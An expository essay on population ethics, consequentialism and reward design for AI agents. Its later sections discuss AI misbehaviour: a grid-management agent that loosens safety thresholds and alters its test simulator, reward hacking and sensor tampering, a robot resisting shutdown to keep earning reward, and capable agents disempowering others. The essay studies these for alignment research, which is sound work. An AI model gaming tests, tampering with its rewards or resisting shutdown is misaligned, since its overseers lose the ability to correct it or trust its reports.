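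Critical levels lead to the Sadistic Conclusion too. With α = 2, adding ten people at 1 lowers W by 10, while adding one person at −5 lowers it by only 7. Arrhenius derives the stronger result that for any population in which everyone has negative utility, there is a worse one in which everyone has positive utility. For example, 100 people at −10 give W = −1,200, while 1,000 people at 0.5 give −1,500. A larger population can also be worse when everyone in it is better off, since 300 people at 1.5 give −150 and 100 people at 1 give −100.

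Lowering α makes these results less troubling but brings back the Repugnant Conclusion in a slightly different form. With α = 2, just over 8,000 people at 2.1 are better than 100 people at 10. Greaves describes this as a dilemma, and *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* likewise concludes that critical-level views can't avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

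Compromises between the total and the average also have problems. Ng proposed multiplying average utility by 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where n is the population size and k is between 0 and 1, so that population size matters less as it grows. Arrhenius takes k = 0.9 and a world with one person at utility 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the rule ranks adding a person with negative utility above adding two with positive utility. Theodore Sider described a rule that lists people with positive utility from best off to worst off and gives each person k times the weight of the one before. This avoids both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, but with k = 0.9 it ranks (100, 20) above (61, 61), which has a higher total and no inequality. Sider offered the rule only to show what was logically possible.

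### Arrhenius's theorems

Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems showing that every rule will have some such problem. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, gives a three-step proof of one of them. It uses these conditions:

1. Dominance addition: if we make everyone better off and add people with lives worth living, the new world is at least as good.
2. Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people, and any lower level for everyone else, there is some number of worse-off people large enough that it would be at least as good for everybody to share a level in between.
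3. Egalitarian dominance: of two equal-sized populations without inequality, the one with the higher level is better.

| Step | World | Why it is at least as good as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 people at 10 | |
| 1 | 100 people at 11 and 20,000 at 0.1 | Dominance addition |
| 2 | 20,100 people at 0.2 | Inequality aversion, if 20,000 is a large enough number |
| 3 | 20,100 people at 0.3 | Egalitarian dominance, which makes it strictly better |

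By transitivity, a world of 20,100 people with lives barely worth living is better than a world of 100 people with excellent lives. The same steps work for any starting population, so the three conditions imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Step 1 fails under the average and critical-level views, and step 2 fails under Sider's rule.

Someone who dislikes the Repugnant Conclusion may find step 1 easy to reject, since it adds 20,000 people with very poor lives. Arrhenius's theorem from 2000 doesn't need that step. One of its conditions is that raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can outweigh one person's fall to slightly below zero. Together with two other weak conditions, this implies that we must accept the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or an ordering that sometimes ranks inequality with a lower average above equality with a higher one.

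*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics (Arrhenius 2011)* also replaces the demand to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker one, to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This is the conclusion that a world of excellent lives is worse than one with any number of terrible lives and enough barely good ones. The total view implies this too. A thousand people at −10 and 120,000 at 0.1 have a total of 2,000, more than the 1,000 of our 100 happy people. Giving suffering ten times as much weight doesn't prevent this, since just over a million people at 0.1 would then be enough.

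### Accepting the conclusion

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers, economists and others, including Zuber and Venkatesh, agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They didn't endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and their reasons for agreeing differed. Some think our intuitions are unreliable here, because we can't grasp very large numbers or because we imagine ourselves in the smaller, happier population. Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion, doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning, or expect the problem never to arise in practice. They also note that Parfit, late in his career, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

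The point about large numbers is less helpful against the theorem's individual steps, which we also judge by intuition. If we can't trust our reaction to 20,000 people at 0.1, we should be careful about inequality aversion too, since it assumes that *some* number of small gains is large enough. Thomas notes that this condition is plausible partly because we assume that small steps connect excellent lives to barely good ones. We could say instead that no number of barely good lives is worth one excellent life, but then a slight difference somewhere along the scale must matter more than any number of people, as in the argument from a death to a headache.

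Giving up transitivity also blocks the proof, but then no W can represent the ranking. Many philosophers prefer to leave some worlds unranked.

### Neither better nor worse

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If "neutral" means "equally good", this view fails. Adding Cara with utility 1 would be as good as not adding her, and so would adding her with utility 5. The two additions would then be equally good, although Cara is better off with utility 5.

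Critical ranges avoid this by leaving some worlds unranked. Suppose the range is from 0 to 5. One world is at least as good as another if the critical-level formula ranks it at least as high for every α in the range. If each world ranks higher than the other for some α in the range, neither is better and they aren't equally good. Adding Cara at 1 is an improvement if α = 0 but not if α = 5, so it makes the world neither better nor worse. The same is true of adding her at 4, though that is still better than adding her at 1. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga caution in *The structure of critical sets* that the range in the formula may differ from the set of levels at which an extra life leaves two worlds unranked. With our range, adding someone at exactly 5 is an improvement, because it raises W for every α below 5 and leaves it unchanged for α = 5.

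On this view, 20,000 people at 0.1 aren't better than 100 people at 10, so we avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but the 100 people aren't better either. Similarly, adding one person at −5 is neither better nor worse than adding ten at 1. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem doesn't assume that every pair of worlds is ranked, and one of its conditions rules out verdicts of this kind by requiring that adding people with lives worth living be at least as good as adding some number of people with terrible lives.

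Neutral additions can also cancel out losses. Suppose we lower the utility of the 100 people from 10 to 6 and add 1,000 people at utility 1. W rises from 1,000 to 1,600 if α = 0 and falls from 500 to −3,900 if α = 5. So the change doesn't make the world worse, even though it harms everyone who would have existed anyway and the additions were supposed to make no difference.

### Should an AI have a fixed utility function?

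*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) argues that, because of such theorems, AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't maximise a fixed utility function. Its examples include autonomous weapons and software that helps hospitals allocate scarce resources. Training a system on human judgments doesn't avoid the problem, because any complete ranking it learns must violate one of the theorems' conditions. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to choose which one while people disagree so much.

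Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective instead, for example by leaving some worlds unranked. Adding the requirement that the 100 happy people be at least as good as the crowd at 0.3 turns the table of steps into a cycle of four comparisons. He proves that at least two of them must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the other three would settle it by transitivity.

Another way is to give each comparison a probability, such as 70% that x is better than y. Whichever complete ranking is correct, it must violate at least one of the four comparisons, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is ¼ or more. For a cycle of n comparisons, the bound is 1/n.

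An agent still has to choose, however, and doing nothing is one of its options. Eckersley recognises this and suggests that the agent could ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a clearly better action, but he considers none of these ideal. An agent with a critical range that chooses at random can switch from adding Cara at 4 to not adding her, and then to adding her at 1. Each switch is between unranked worlds, but the last world is worse than the first.

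If the agent has probabilities, it could take the action most likely to be best when that action's lead is large enough, and otherwise ask. But suppose it gives a probability of one third to each of the three voters' rankings from the majority voting example under Arrow's theorem. Each option then beats the next with probability two thirds, a lead of one third. If that lead is enough and the agent compares two options at a time, its choices will form a cycle.

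The agent could avoid the circle by maximising expected value, which is the average of the rival W's weighted by their probabilities. But that average is a fixed utility function. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the options that are best on the total and critical-level views, even if the agent thinks those views are probably wrong. Suppose the agent gives the average view a probability of 99% and the total view 1%, and counts a unit of each equally. On the average view, 100 people at 10 are better than 20,000 at 0.1 by 9.9, which contributes 9.8 after weighting. On the total view, the 20,000 are better by 1,000, which contributes 10, so the agent chooses the 20,000. A different exchange rate between the two views would only change how many people are needed for the total view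 to outweigh the average view.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives won't unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove this, and an agent unsure whether to adopt the total or critical-level view could still benefit under both from controlling more resources. His proposal is more convincing as a reason for an AI to consult people before acting on a disputed comparison, if someone is available to answer and has a better way of deciding.

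### Infinite worlds

If the universe or the future has no end, there may be infinitely many people. Total utility is then infinite both in a world where everyone has utility 1 and in a world where everyone has utility 2, although everyone is better off in the second. Average utility is higher in the second world, but it doesn't change if we cure a million people of a painful disease.

We could try to compare infinite worlds without adding anything up, using only anonymity and strong Pareto. But these principles now conflict. Consider two worlds with the same people, listed in the same order:

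x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

y = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

The second person is better off in y and nobody is worse off, so y is better by strong Pareto. But both worlds have infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so we can turn x into y by rearranging who has which utility. If no rearrangement changes a world's value, x and y are equally good. Raising every second 0 in x to 1 would help infinitely many people, yet the result would still be a rearrangement of x. Weak Pareto conflicts with the same assumption. If there is one person with each integer as their utility, raising everyone by 1 leaves the same collection of utilities.

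We could keep anonymity for all rearrangements and give up the Pareto principle, but then we would have to say that helping all those people achieves nothing. Most writers restrict anonymity instead. If it applies only when finitely many people change places, it is compatible with strong Pareto. However, *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* discusses the Diamond-Basu-Mitra result that no numerical W can satisfy both the Pareto principle and this limited anonymity for all infinite lists of utilities, so Claim 1 fails here, as it did for leximin.

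We could also add up utilities in order of time and see which world is ahead in the long run. In our example, y is ahead by 1 from the second person onwards. But the result can depend on the order. Comparing x with (0, 1, 0, 1, …), we find that x is alternately ahead by 1 and level, so it seems at least as good. If we count the second person before the first, the fourth before the third, and so on, the other world seems at least as good instead. Someone who agrees with Sidgwick that dates don't matter in themselves has no reason to prefer either order.

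We can avoid relying on an order by comparing worlds person by person. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, replace full anonymity with the principle that rearranging *both* worlds in the same way doesn't change how they compare. They identify a utilitarian ranking, which also covers prospects, as the most complete one that satisfies this principle, strong Pareto and three further conditions. It can rank y above x, but no ranking that satisfies the principle can place x above (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Swapping each pair of neighbours in both worlds turns each world into the other, so if x were better than the other world, the other world would also have to be better than x.

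Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, also keeps the Pareto principle, and argues that many infinite worlds are then incomparable. Suppose two worlds have no people in common, and each has infinitely many people at utility 1 and infinitely many at 0. If pairs of worlds with the same pattern of utilities must compare in the same way, these two are either equally good or incomparable. Suppose they are equally good. Raising one person in the second world from 0 to 1 leaves the pattern unchanged, so the second world would still be exactly as good as the first, and no better than it was before the change. That violates the Pareto principle, so the two worlds must be incomparable. An agent whose choices affect who exists in an infinite future may therefore get no guidance from the ranking about most of those choices.

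Discounting, which a reinforcement learner's return already uses, keeps W finite as long as utilities are bounded. With one person at each time step and a discount factor of 0.9, a world where everyone has utility 1 has a value of 10, and a world where everyone has utility 2 has a value of 20. But the person a hundred steps later counts only about 0.00003 times as much as the first, so swapping those two people's utilities can change the value of the world.

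## Goals that a function of well-being leaves out

All the rules so far judge a world by how well off its people are, however many people it contains. An agent that follows one of these rules can't have some goals that many people have. Each claim in the series that leads to the sum over people and time excludes at least one of these goals.

| If the agent accepts | it can't have the ultimate goal that |
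|---|---|
| A sum over time (claim 5) | people's lives get better instead of worse |
| A plain sum (claim 4) | nobody falls below a decent minimum |
| Separability (claim 3) | the gap between the best off and worst off is small |
| Welfarism (claim 2) | a landscape that nobody will ever see survives |
| Consequentialism, if outcomes leave out the agent's own acts | it keeps its promises |

The agent may still pursue any of these goals as a means to well-being. A robot that maximises total well-being will usually keep its promises, because Ann and Bob can plan better if they can rely on it. But it will break a promise whenever doing so makes the total even slightly higher.

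Some of these goals need only a small change to W. To secure a decent minimum, we can add a penalty for each person below it, as Sakamoto does. Protecting the landscape requires W to depend on something besides utilities. Promise-keeping looks harder to include, because it concerns what the robot does rather than how things turn out.

### Turning a rule into a ranking

Suppose the robot has promised to take Ann to the station. If it keeps the promise, Ann and Bob have utilities (5, 5). If it helps Bob instead, Ann finds another lift and the utilities are (5, 8). The sum is higher when the robot breaks the promise, at 13 rather than 10. But a full description of the second world includes the broken promise. If W subtracts 10 for that, the second world's value falls to 3, and keeping the promise is better.

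Philosophers call this move consequentialising. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, gave the usual method, which is to count whatever features of an act are relevant under a moral theory as part of the act's consequences. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this method works for any plausible moral theory.

Portmore and Dreier want this for different reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains. Portmore finds it compelling that we may always bring about the outcome we have most reason to prefer, and wants to keep this idea without accepting that we may kill one person whenever that raises total happiness. Dreier thinks that two theories that always agree about what to do differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so he considers the contrast between consequentialist theories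 and the rest unimportant. Seth Lazar's reason is practical, and someone designing a robot has much the same one. Once we have a ranking of outcomes, we can use decision theory to work out how to act under uncertainty.

The designer has to decide how bad a broken promise is. If the penalty is 10, the robot will break its promise when doing so gains Bob 11. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes the standard way to represent an absolute rule, which is to give violations infinite disvalue. But a robot that puts keeping promises before everything else will give up any benefit to make a violation slightly less likely. It may refuse to fetch Bob's medicine because the trip has a tiny chance of making it late for Ann.

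### Whose promise it is

Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Many people think he should keep it. But if W falls with each broken promise, Abe should break his, because one broken promise is better than two. Nozick made the same point about rights. Under a "utilitarianism of rights", we should minimise violations, even by committing one ourselves. Nozick instead saw rights as side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal.

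To turn a side constraint into a ranking of worlds, we have to give each agent their own ranking. Abe's ranking puts the world where he keeps his promise first, while a bystander's may put it second. Portmore defends this by saying that people have a special responsibility for their own acts. An agent's ranking may also have to change over time. A strict side constraint forbids breaking a promise today even to avoid breaking two tomorrow, but a robot that minimises the number of promises it ever breaks will break the one today.

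Common-sense morality also includes permissions. In an example from the encyclopedia, you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, but two strangers in equal pain need only one each. It seems that you may either keep the tablets or give them away. A theory that Portmore calls Schefflerian utilitarianism gets this result by ranking acts in two ways. One ranking counts only other people's utility, and the other counts everyone's but multiplies yours by ten. If relief is worth 1 to each person, giving the tablets away ranks higher on the first, by 2 to 0, and keeping them ranks higher on the second, by 10 to 2. Under this theory, an act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both, so you may do either.

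### Theories that don't fit a single ranking

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that stretching consequentialism this far leaves something behind. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete, transitive ranking of worlds such that the right options are always the highest-ranked ones. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

1. Agent neutrality: which of a given set of worlds it is right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
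2. No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
3. Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, then y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

The conditions produce a ranking because we can construct one from choices between pairs of worlds. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, then by dominance it would be wrong to choose any of the three when all were available, which would be a dilemma.

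Side constraints violate agent neutrality. A theory that absolutely forbids violating any right allows dilemmas if people's rights can conflict. Dominance rules out satisficing, the view that an option is right if it is good enough, for example if its total well-being is at least 80% of the best available.

| Options | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80 and 120 | 100 and 120 | 80 |
| 100, 80 and 60 | 100 and 80 | 60 |

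Choosing the world with 80 is wrong in the first row and right in the second, although the world with 100 is available in both. Voorhoeve's limited aggregation also violates dominance, since its verdict switches from preventing injuries to curing headaches when the dying person can no longer be saved.

Defenders of consequentialising can accept rankings that vary from agent to agent. Brown replies that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. This hardly matters to someone with one robot, since the robot needs only its own ranking. But if there are two robots, and each ranks outcomes only by how well it keeps its own promises, they have different objectives, and neither will break a promise to stop the other from breaking several.

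We could also get around dominance by including the available options in the description of each world. Choosing 80 when 120 was possible would then be a different outcome from choosing 80 when it wasn't. But if no outcome can occur in two situations, dominance never applies, and any pattern of choices is consistent with maximising some ranking of outcomes.

Another objection is that the ranking gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross held that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking it is wrong. Paul Hurley argues that Kantian and Aristotelian ethics can't be consequentialised, because the recipe omits features that these theories use to judge acts. These objections are serious if we want to know why promises matter, but less serious if we only want the robot to keep them.

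### Why welfarists can't use the same method

A welfarist can't subtract 10 from a world's value for a broken promise. If Ann and Bob have (5, 5) whether or not the robot keeps its word, W must give both worlds the same value. A welfarist also can't give Abe a ranking of his own, since W depends only on how well off people are, not on who did what. The welfarism theorem is one defence of this restriction. Kaplow and Shavell's result is another, since a penalty of 10 makes W rank a kept promise with (5, 5) above a broken one with (9, 9), even though both people are better off with the broken one.

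A welfarist could count a broken promise as a harm to the person who relied on it, and so assign that person a lower utility. This gives the robot a reason to keep its word, but not a side constraint against breaking it. The harm to Ann is equally bad whether the robot or Bob breaks a promise to her, so the robot should still break one promise to prevent two similar ones from being broken. However broad the account of well-being, an agent that follows a welfarist ranking should minimise such harms overall.

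### What coherence implies about artificial agents

Some writers on AI safety expect advanced agents to have no side constraints anyway, because of an argument about exploitation. Suppose a robot prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and will pay a penny each time it can swap what it has for something it prefers. After three trades, it has the item it started with and three fewer pennies. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the argument based on such cases. The premises are that anyone who violates an axiom of expected utility theory is open to trades that guarantee a loss, that developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and that competent agents avoid guaranteed losses. The conclusion is that advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility.

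People often add that this utility will depend only on the state of the world. An agent with a utility function like this has no rules about its own conduct, cares about the whole future, and can nearly always use more resources to make its preferred state more likely. One name for it is a WorldSUM agent (short for "world-state utility maximiser"). A robot that maximised everyone's total well-being would share these features, despite its benevolent goal.

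The added step doesn't follow, because a utility function can also cover actions and histories. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) shows that any behaviour maximises some function of this kind. For any policy, let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy chooses action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, so no other policy can score higher. A robot that constantly twitches therefore maximises a utility function. So does the robot that pays three pennies to end up where it began, if its function ranks going round the circle highest.

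We can use the same freedom to build in a rule, such as one against lying. For example, one program might be a planner that chooses actions only by their results. A second program gets 1 for copying the planner's action, unless that action is a lie, in which case it gets 1 for staying silent. The second program is coherent and never lies. An agent's concerns can also be narrow. A chess program that chooses only among legal moves can beat any human without evaluating whether to bribe its opponent.

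Two of the axioms, continuity and completeness, are doubtful for artificial agents as well. Bales finds no exploitation argument for continuity. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small, but it gets something it wants in return, so the loss isn't guaranteed. The robot that puts its promises before everything else violates continuity in this way, and nobody can use its absolute rule to exploit it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or risk guaranteed losses. Bales reports that Thornley also doubts that an exploitation argument can establish completeness. An agent that leaves some options unranked can protect itself by remembering what it has turned down. For example, if it has already given up adding Cara at utility 4, it can refuse to add her at utility 1.

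Coherence may still push agents towards goals about the world, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues. An agent that already cares about outcomes, but inconsistently, would presumably start to care about them more consistently rather than start twitching. This plausible argument assumes that the agent cares about outcomes to begin with. Shah accepts that nobody would deliberately build an intelligent robot that only twitches, and says the question is then what people are likely to build. Training on results is attractive because it is often easier to check whether a program works than whether its author behaved honestly at every step.

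Preferences about actions don't guarantee safety either. If a robot gets 1 point for every honest statement and maximises its total, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could make more honest statements by staying on. If it instead loses 1 point for every lie, being switched off would not lower its total.

### Rewards that depend only on outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study what happens when a very capable agent cares only about outcomes. A designer has a true reward function r\*, which gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, regardless of how the outcome came about. Because r\* is too complex to write down, the agent receives a substitute, r̂. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂.

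The result is a catastrophe if its expected true reward is below some threshold V† between two baselines. The first is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The second is the best expected true reward from competently pursuing a goal unrelated to r\*. Marklund and colleagues assume that the second is much lower, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

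Their main theorem gives the minimum information about r\* that r̂ must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far V† lies above the reward from pursuing an unrelated goal. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward from the unrelated goal.

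A simple example shows why we divide by p. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest r̂ in the attainable group, so the designer has to make sure that the outcome with the highest r̂ is acceptable in nearly every group. This takes about a million times as much information as doing it for one group.

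If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, r̂ must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which isn't impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect far more in practice. For a program that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome takes terabytes, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on how many bits it takes to describe one, so it reaches terabytes only if they are almost unimaginably rare.

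The theorem also assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same reward, but they still assume that the rewards of different groups are unrelated. Human preferences have much more structure than this. If r\* depends only on well-being, for instance, all outcomes with the same utilities have the same reward, though the designer still has to convey what makes people well off.

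Their example doesn't depend on the size of the bound. A program that manages an electricity grid gets reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. A less capable program couldn't do this. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about r\* allows some r̂ to do better than an uninformed policy if we limit how hard the agent optimises it. Developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early.

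Marklund and colleagues contrast such rewards with deontological ones, which evaluate actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. The theorem doesn't apply to deontological rewards, but they can't reward an agent for curing cancer in a way that nobody has thought of. Consequentialising blurs the contrast, because we could count "the robot stayed silent" as an outcome. But a robot can nearly always stay silent, so p would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only a few bits. The danger in the model comes from goals that an agent can reach only by finding unusual routes through a complicated world.

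### Reinforcement learners and utilitarians

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learners are in effect hedonistic act utilitarians, who judge each act by how much pleasure it leads to. She says both take what is good as fixed from outside, try to maximise it over the long run, and use an immediate signal, reward or pleasure, to decide what to do. She also compares reward hacking, in which a program gets reward in a way its designer didn't intend, with Bentham's remark that the children's game of push-pin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

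The comparison is right about maximising, but maximising is only part of utilitarianism. A reinforcement learner adds up rewards over time, and these need not measure anyone's well-being. A chess program may get a reward of 1 for a win, even if Ann never sees the game and gains nothing from it. Using the same learning method, a designer could reward a robot for making Ann miserable, or penalise it for each lie it tells. Even if reward were the program's own pleasure, a program that maximised it would be an egoist, whereas a utilitarian counts everybody's pleasure. Roff herself notes that the learner, unlike Mill's utilitarian, has no social feelings and no idea of a wider good.

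Roff's comparison with Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any pleasant experience they like, has the same weakness. She thinks a utilitarian would plug in, just as a reinforcement learner might tamper with its own reward signal. But a utilitarian who could do more good for others outside the machine should stay out. Suppose a designer does make the robot's reward equal to Ann's and Bob's total well-being, as measured by a sensor. If the robot alters the sensor so that it always shows 100, its return rises, but a utilitarian would see no improvement because Ann and Bob are no better off.

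## When a world utility can be given to an agent as a reward

Even if the sensor is accurate and the robot can't tamper with it, the designer has to divide W, the value of a whole world, into a reward for every step. This is easy if W is the sum of people's well-being, but we can't divide most other world utilities this way unless the robot keeps a record of the past.

### Swapping the two sums

Let uᵢₜ be the well-being of person i at step t, counting steps from 0, and let γ be the discount factor. If W is the sum of everyone's discounted well-being, we can do the adding in either order:

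W = Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗuᵢₜ = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ uᵢₜ = Σₜ γᵗRₜ, where Rₜ = Σᵢ uᵢₜ.

The first expression adds up each person's discounted well-being over time and then adds those totals together. The last one is the return of a learner whose reward at each step is the sum of everyone's well-being at that step. For example, suppose Ann has 5, 0 and 2 at three successive steps, Bob has 1, 4 and 4, and γ = 0.9. Ann's discounted total is 6.62 and Bob's is 7.84, which makes 14.46. A robot that receives the rewards 6, 4 and 6 gets the same return without learning how well off each person was. The order of the sums can still be swapped if the run never ends, as long as the number of people is finite and well-being at each step is bounded. It can also be swapped under uncertainty, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

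Besides a common unit for Ann's and Bob's well-being, this calculation makes three assumptions:

1. W is additive across persons, with one term for each person.
2. Each person's term is additive over time, with one term for each moment.
3. The same discount factor applies to everybody.

The current state and action must also determine how well off each person is at that step. If Ann enjoys her lunch less when she had the same thing yesterday, the state has to include what she ate yesterday.

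The population can change during a run. If the reward counts whoever is alive at each step, the robot follows the total view, with a discount for later lives. A designer who prefers a critical-level view can subtract the critical level α from the reward whenever someone is born.

Applying a concave function, such as a logarithm or square root, to each person's utility at every step makes a robot fairer within each step, but not necessarily over people's lives. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid operator that can't accept all the solar power its customers generate. One rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of the power accepted from each customer, so that it never cuts anyone off completely. If the operator applies this rule every hour, the hourly sum of logarithms is a valid reward for fairness within that hour. But suppose Ann and Bob can have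 utilities of (9, 0) on Monday and (0, 9) on Tuesday, or (4, 4) on both days. Adding up square roots day by day gives 6 for the first plan and 8 for the second. Each of them has a total of 9 under the first plan and only 8 under the second, so if a life is as good as the sum of its moments, a robot that maximises the sum of square roots picks the plan that is worse for both.

### Two lives with the same total

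Suppose Ann's well-being over four decades could be 2, 4, 6 and 8, or 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both lives add up to 20, so additivity over time makes them equally good, but many people would much rather have the life that improves. Discounting conflicts with that preference even more. With a discount factor of 0.9 per decade, the improving life is worth 16.3 and the declining one 18.1, so the robot would choose the declining life for Ann.

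A defender of the sum can reply that people are happier when they have something to look forward to and sadder when they remember better days, so two such lives would rarely have the same total in practice. This probably explains part of the intuition. But some people will still prefer the improving life even when the numbers already include hope and regret, and they have to reject additivity over time.

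*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) states that additivity requires preferences in which the past does not affect how much it matters which of two futures we get. It also defines a weaker condition, memorylessness, under which the past may affect how much the choice matters but not which future is better.

Caring about improvement can violate even the weaker condition. Suppose a life is worth its total well-being plus half the amount by which its last moment is better than its first. Then (3, 5) is worth 8 + 1 = 9 and (6, 4) is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so they are equally good. If we put a moment at 2 in front of each, (2, 3, 5) is worth 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 and (2, 6, 4) is worth 12 + 1 = 13. So the two futures are equally good for someone whose life is just starting, but the second is better for someone who has already had a moment at 2.

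In this case, it is enough for the state to record Ann's well-being one step earlier. The robot's reward can then be her current well-being plus half of any rise since that step, or minus half of any fall. For (2, 6, 4) without discounting, the rewards are 2, 8 and 3, which add up to the correct total of 13.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward that an agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out that if the reward may depend on the agent's entire history, the hypothesis holds for any preferences that satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms give every history a utility, and the reward at each step can be the change in that utility. But then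 the agent, or whoever rewards it, has to remember everything that has happened.

Designers normally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference over histories and gambles between them can be represented by such a reward exactly when it satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. They have formalised the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program.

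The new axiom is about putting an experience in front of two possible futures. It says that this multiplies the strength of our preference between the futures by some factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends on the experience but not on the futures. We can test this with gambles, without assigning any utilities. Suppose the experience is an hour's wait, and the futures are a good dinner and a sandwich. Consider these two gambles:

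- heads: wait, then dinner; tails: sandwich now
- heads: wait, then sandwich; tails: dinner now

If γ = 1 and the coin is fair, we must be indifferent between the two gambles. Both make us wait if the coin lands heads, and under the axiom we can't mind delaying the dinner more than delaying the sandwich. If γ = 0.9, the choice of meal matters less when the meal is delayed, so we must be indifferent when the probability of heads is 1/1.9, or about 53%.

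With the fifth axiom, the utility of an experience t followed by a history h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r is the reward. The discount factor may vary from one experience to another, so an ordinary learner with a constant factor needs γ to be the same for all of them. Bowling and colleagues also show how the axiom relates to the two earlier conditions. Additivity is the case where γ is always 1, and memorylessness is what remains if γ may also be greater than 1. Total discounted well-being satisfies the axiom. Our preference for improving lives does not, since no factor can turn a tie between (3, 5) and (6, 4) into a difference.

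A designer who writes down a Markov reward therefore accepts all five axioms, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) emphasises. Abel et al. are especially doubtful about completeness, because some people think that values such as happiness and justice have no common measure. Since a reward requires completeness, it also can't express a critical range, which leaves some worlds unranked.

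A goal can also be about how an agent behaves across several situations. Suppose the robot serves a drink to Ann and then to Bob, and we want it to treat them alike, bringing both of them tea or both of them coffee. With a Markov reward, each drink contributes a fixed amount, so the values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than both of the others. David Abel and others proved in 2021 that every finite environment of the usual kind has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward separates from the rest (Abel and Ho, 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*). Here too we can solve the problem with memory, by including what the robot gave Ann in its state.

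### Combining several rewards into one

Fan and colleagues give their learner one reward for Ann and another for Bob. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when we can replace several such rewards with one. Let J(Ann) and J(Bob) be the expected returns that a policy gives the two people. An objective is any rule that ranks policies by these numbers. Their theorem says that if a Markov reward ranks all policies in the same way as the objective, then some weighted sum does so too:

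R = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ.

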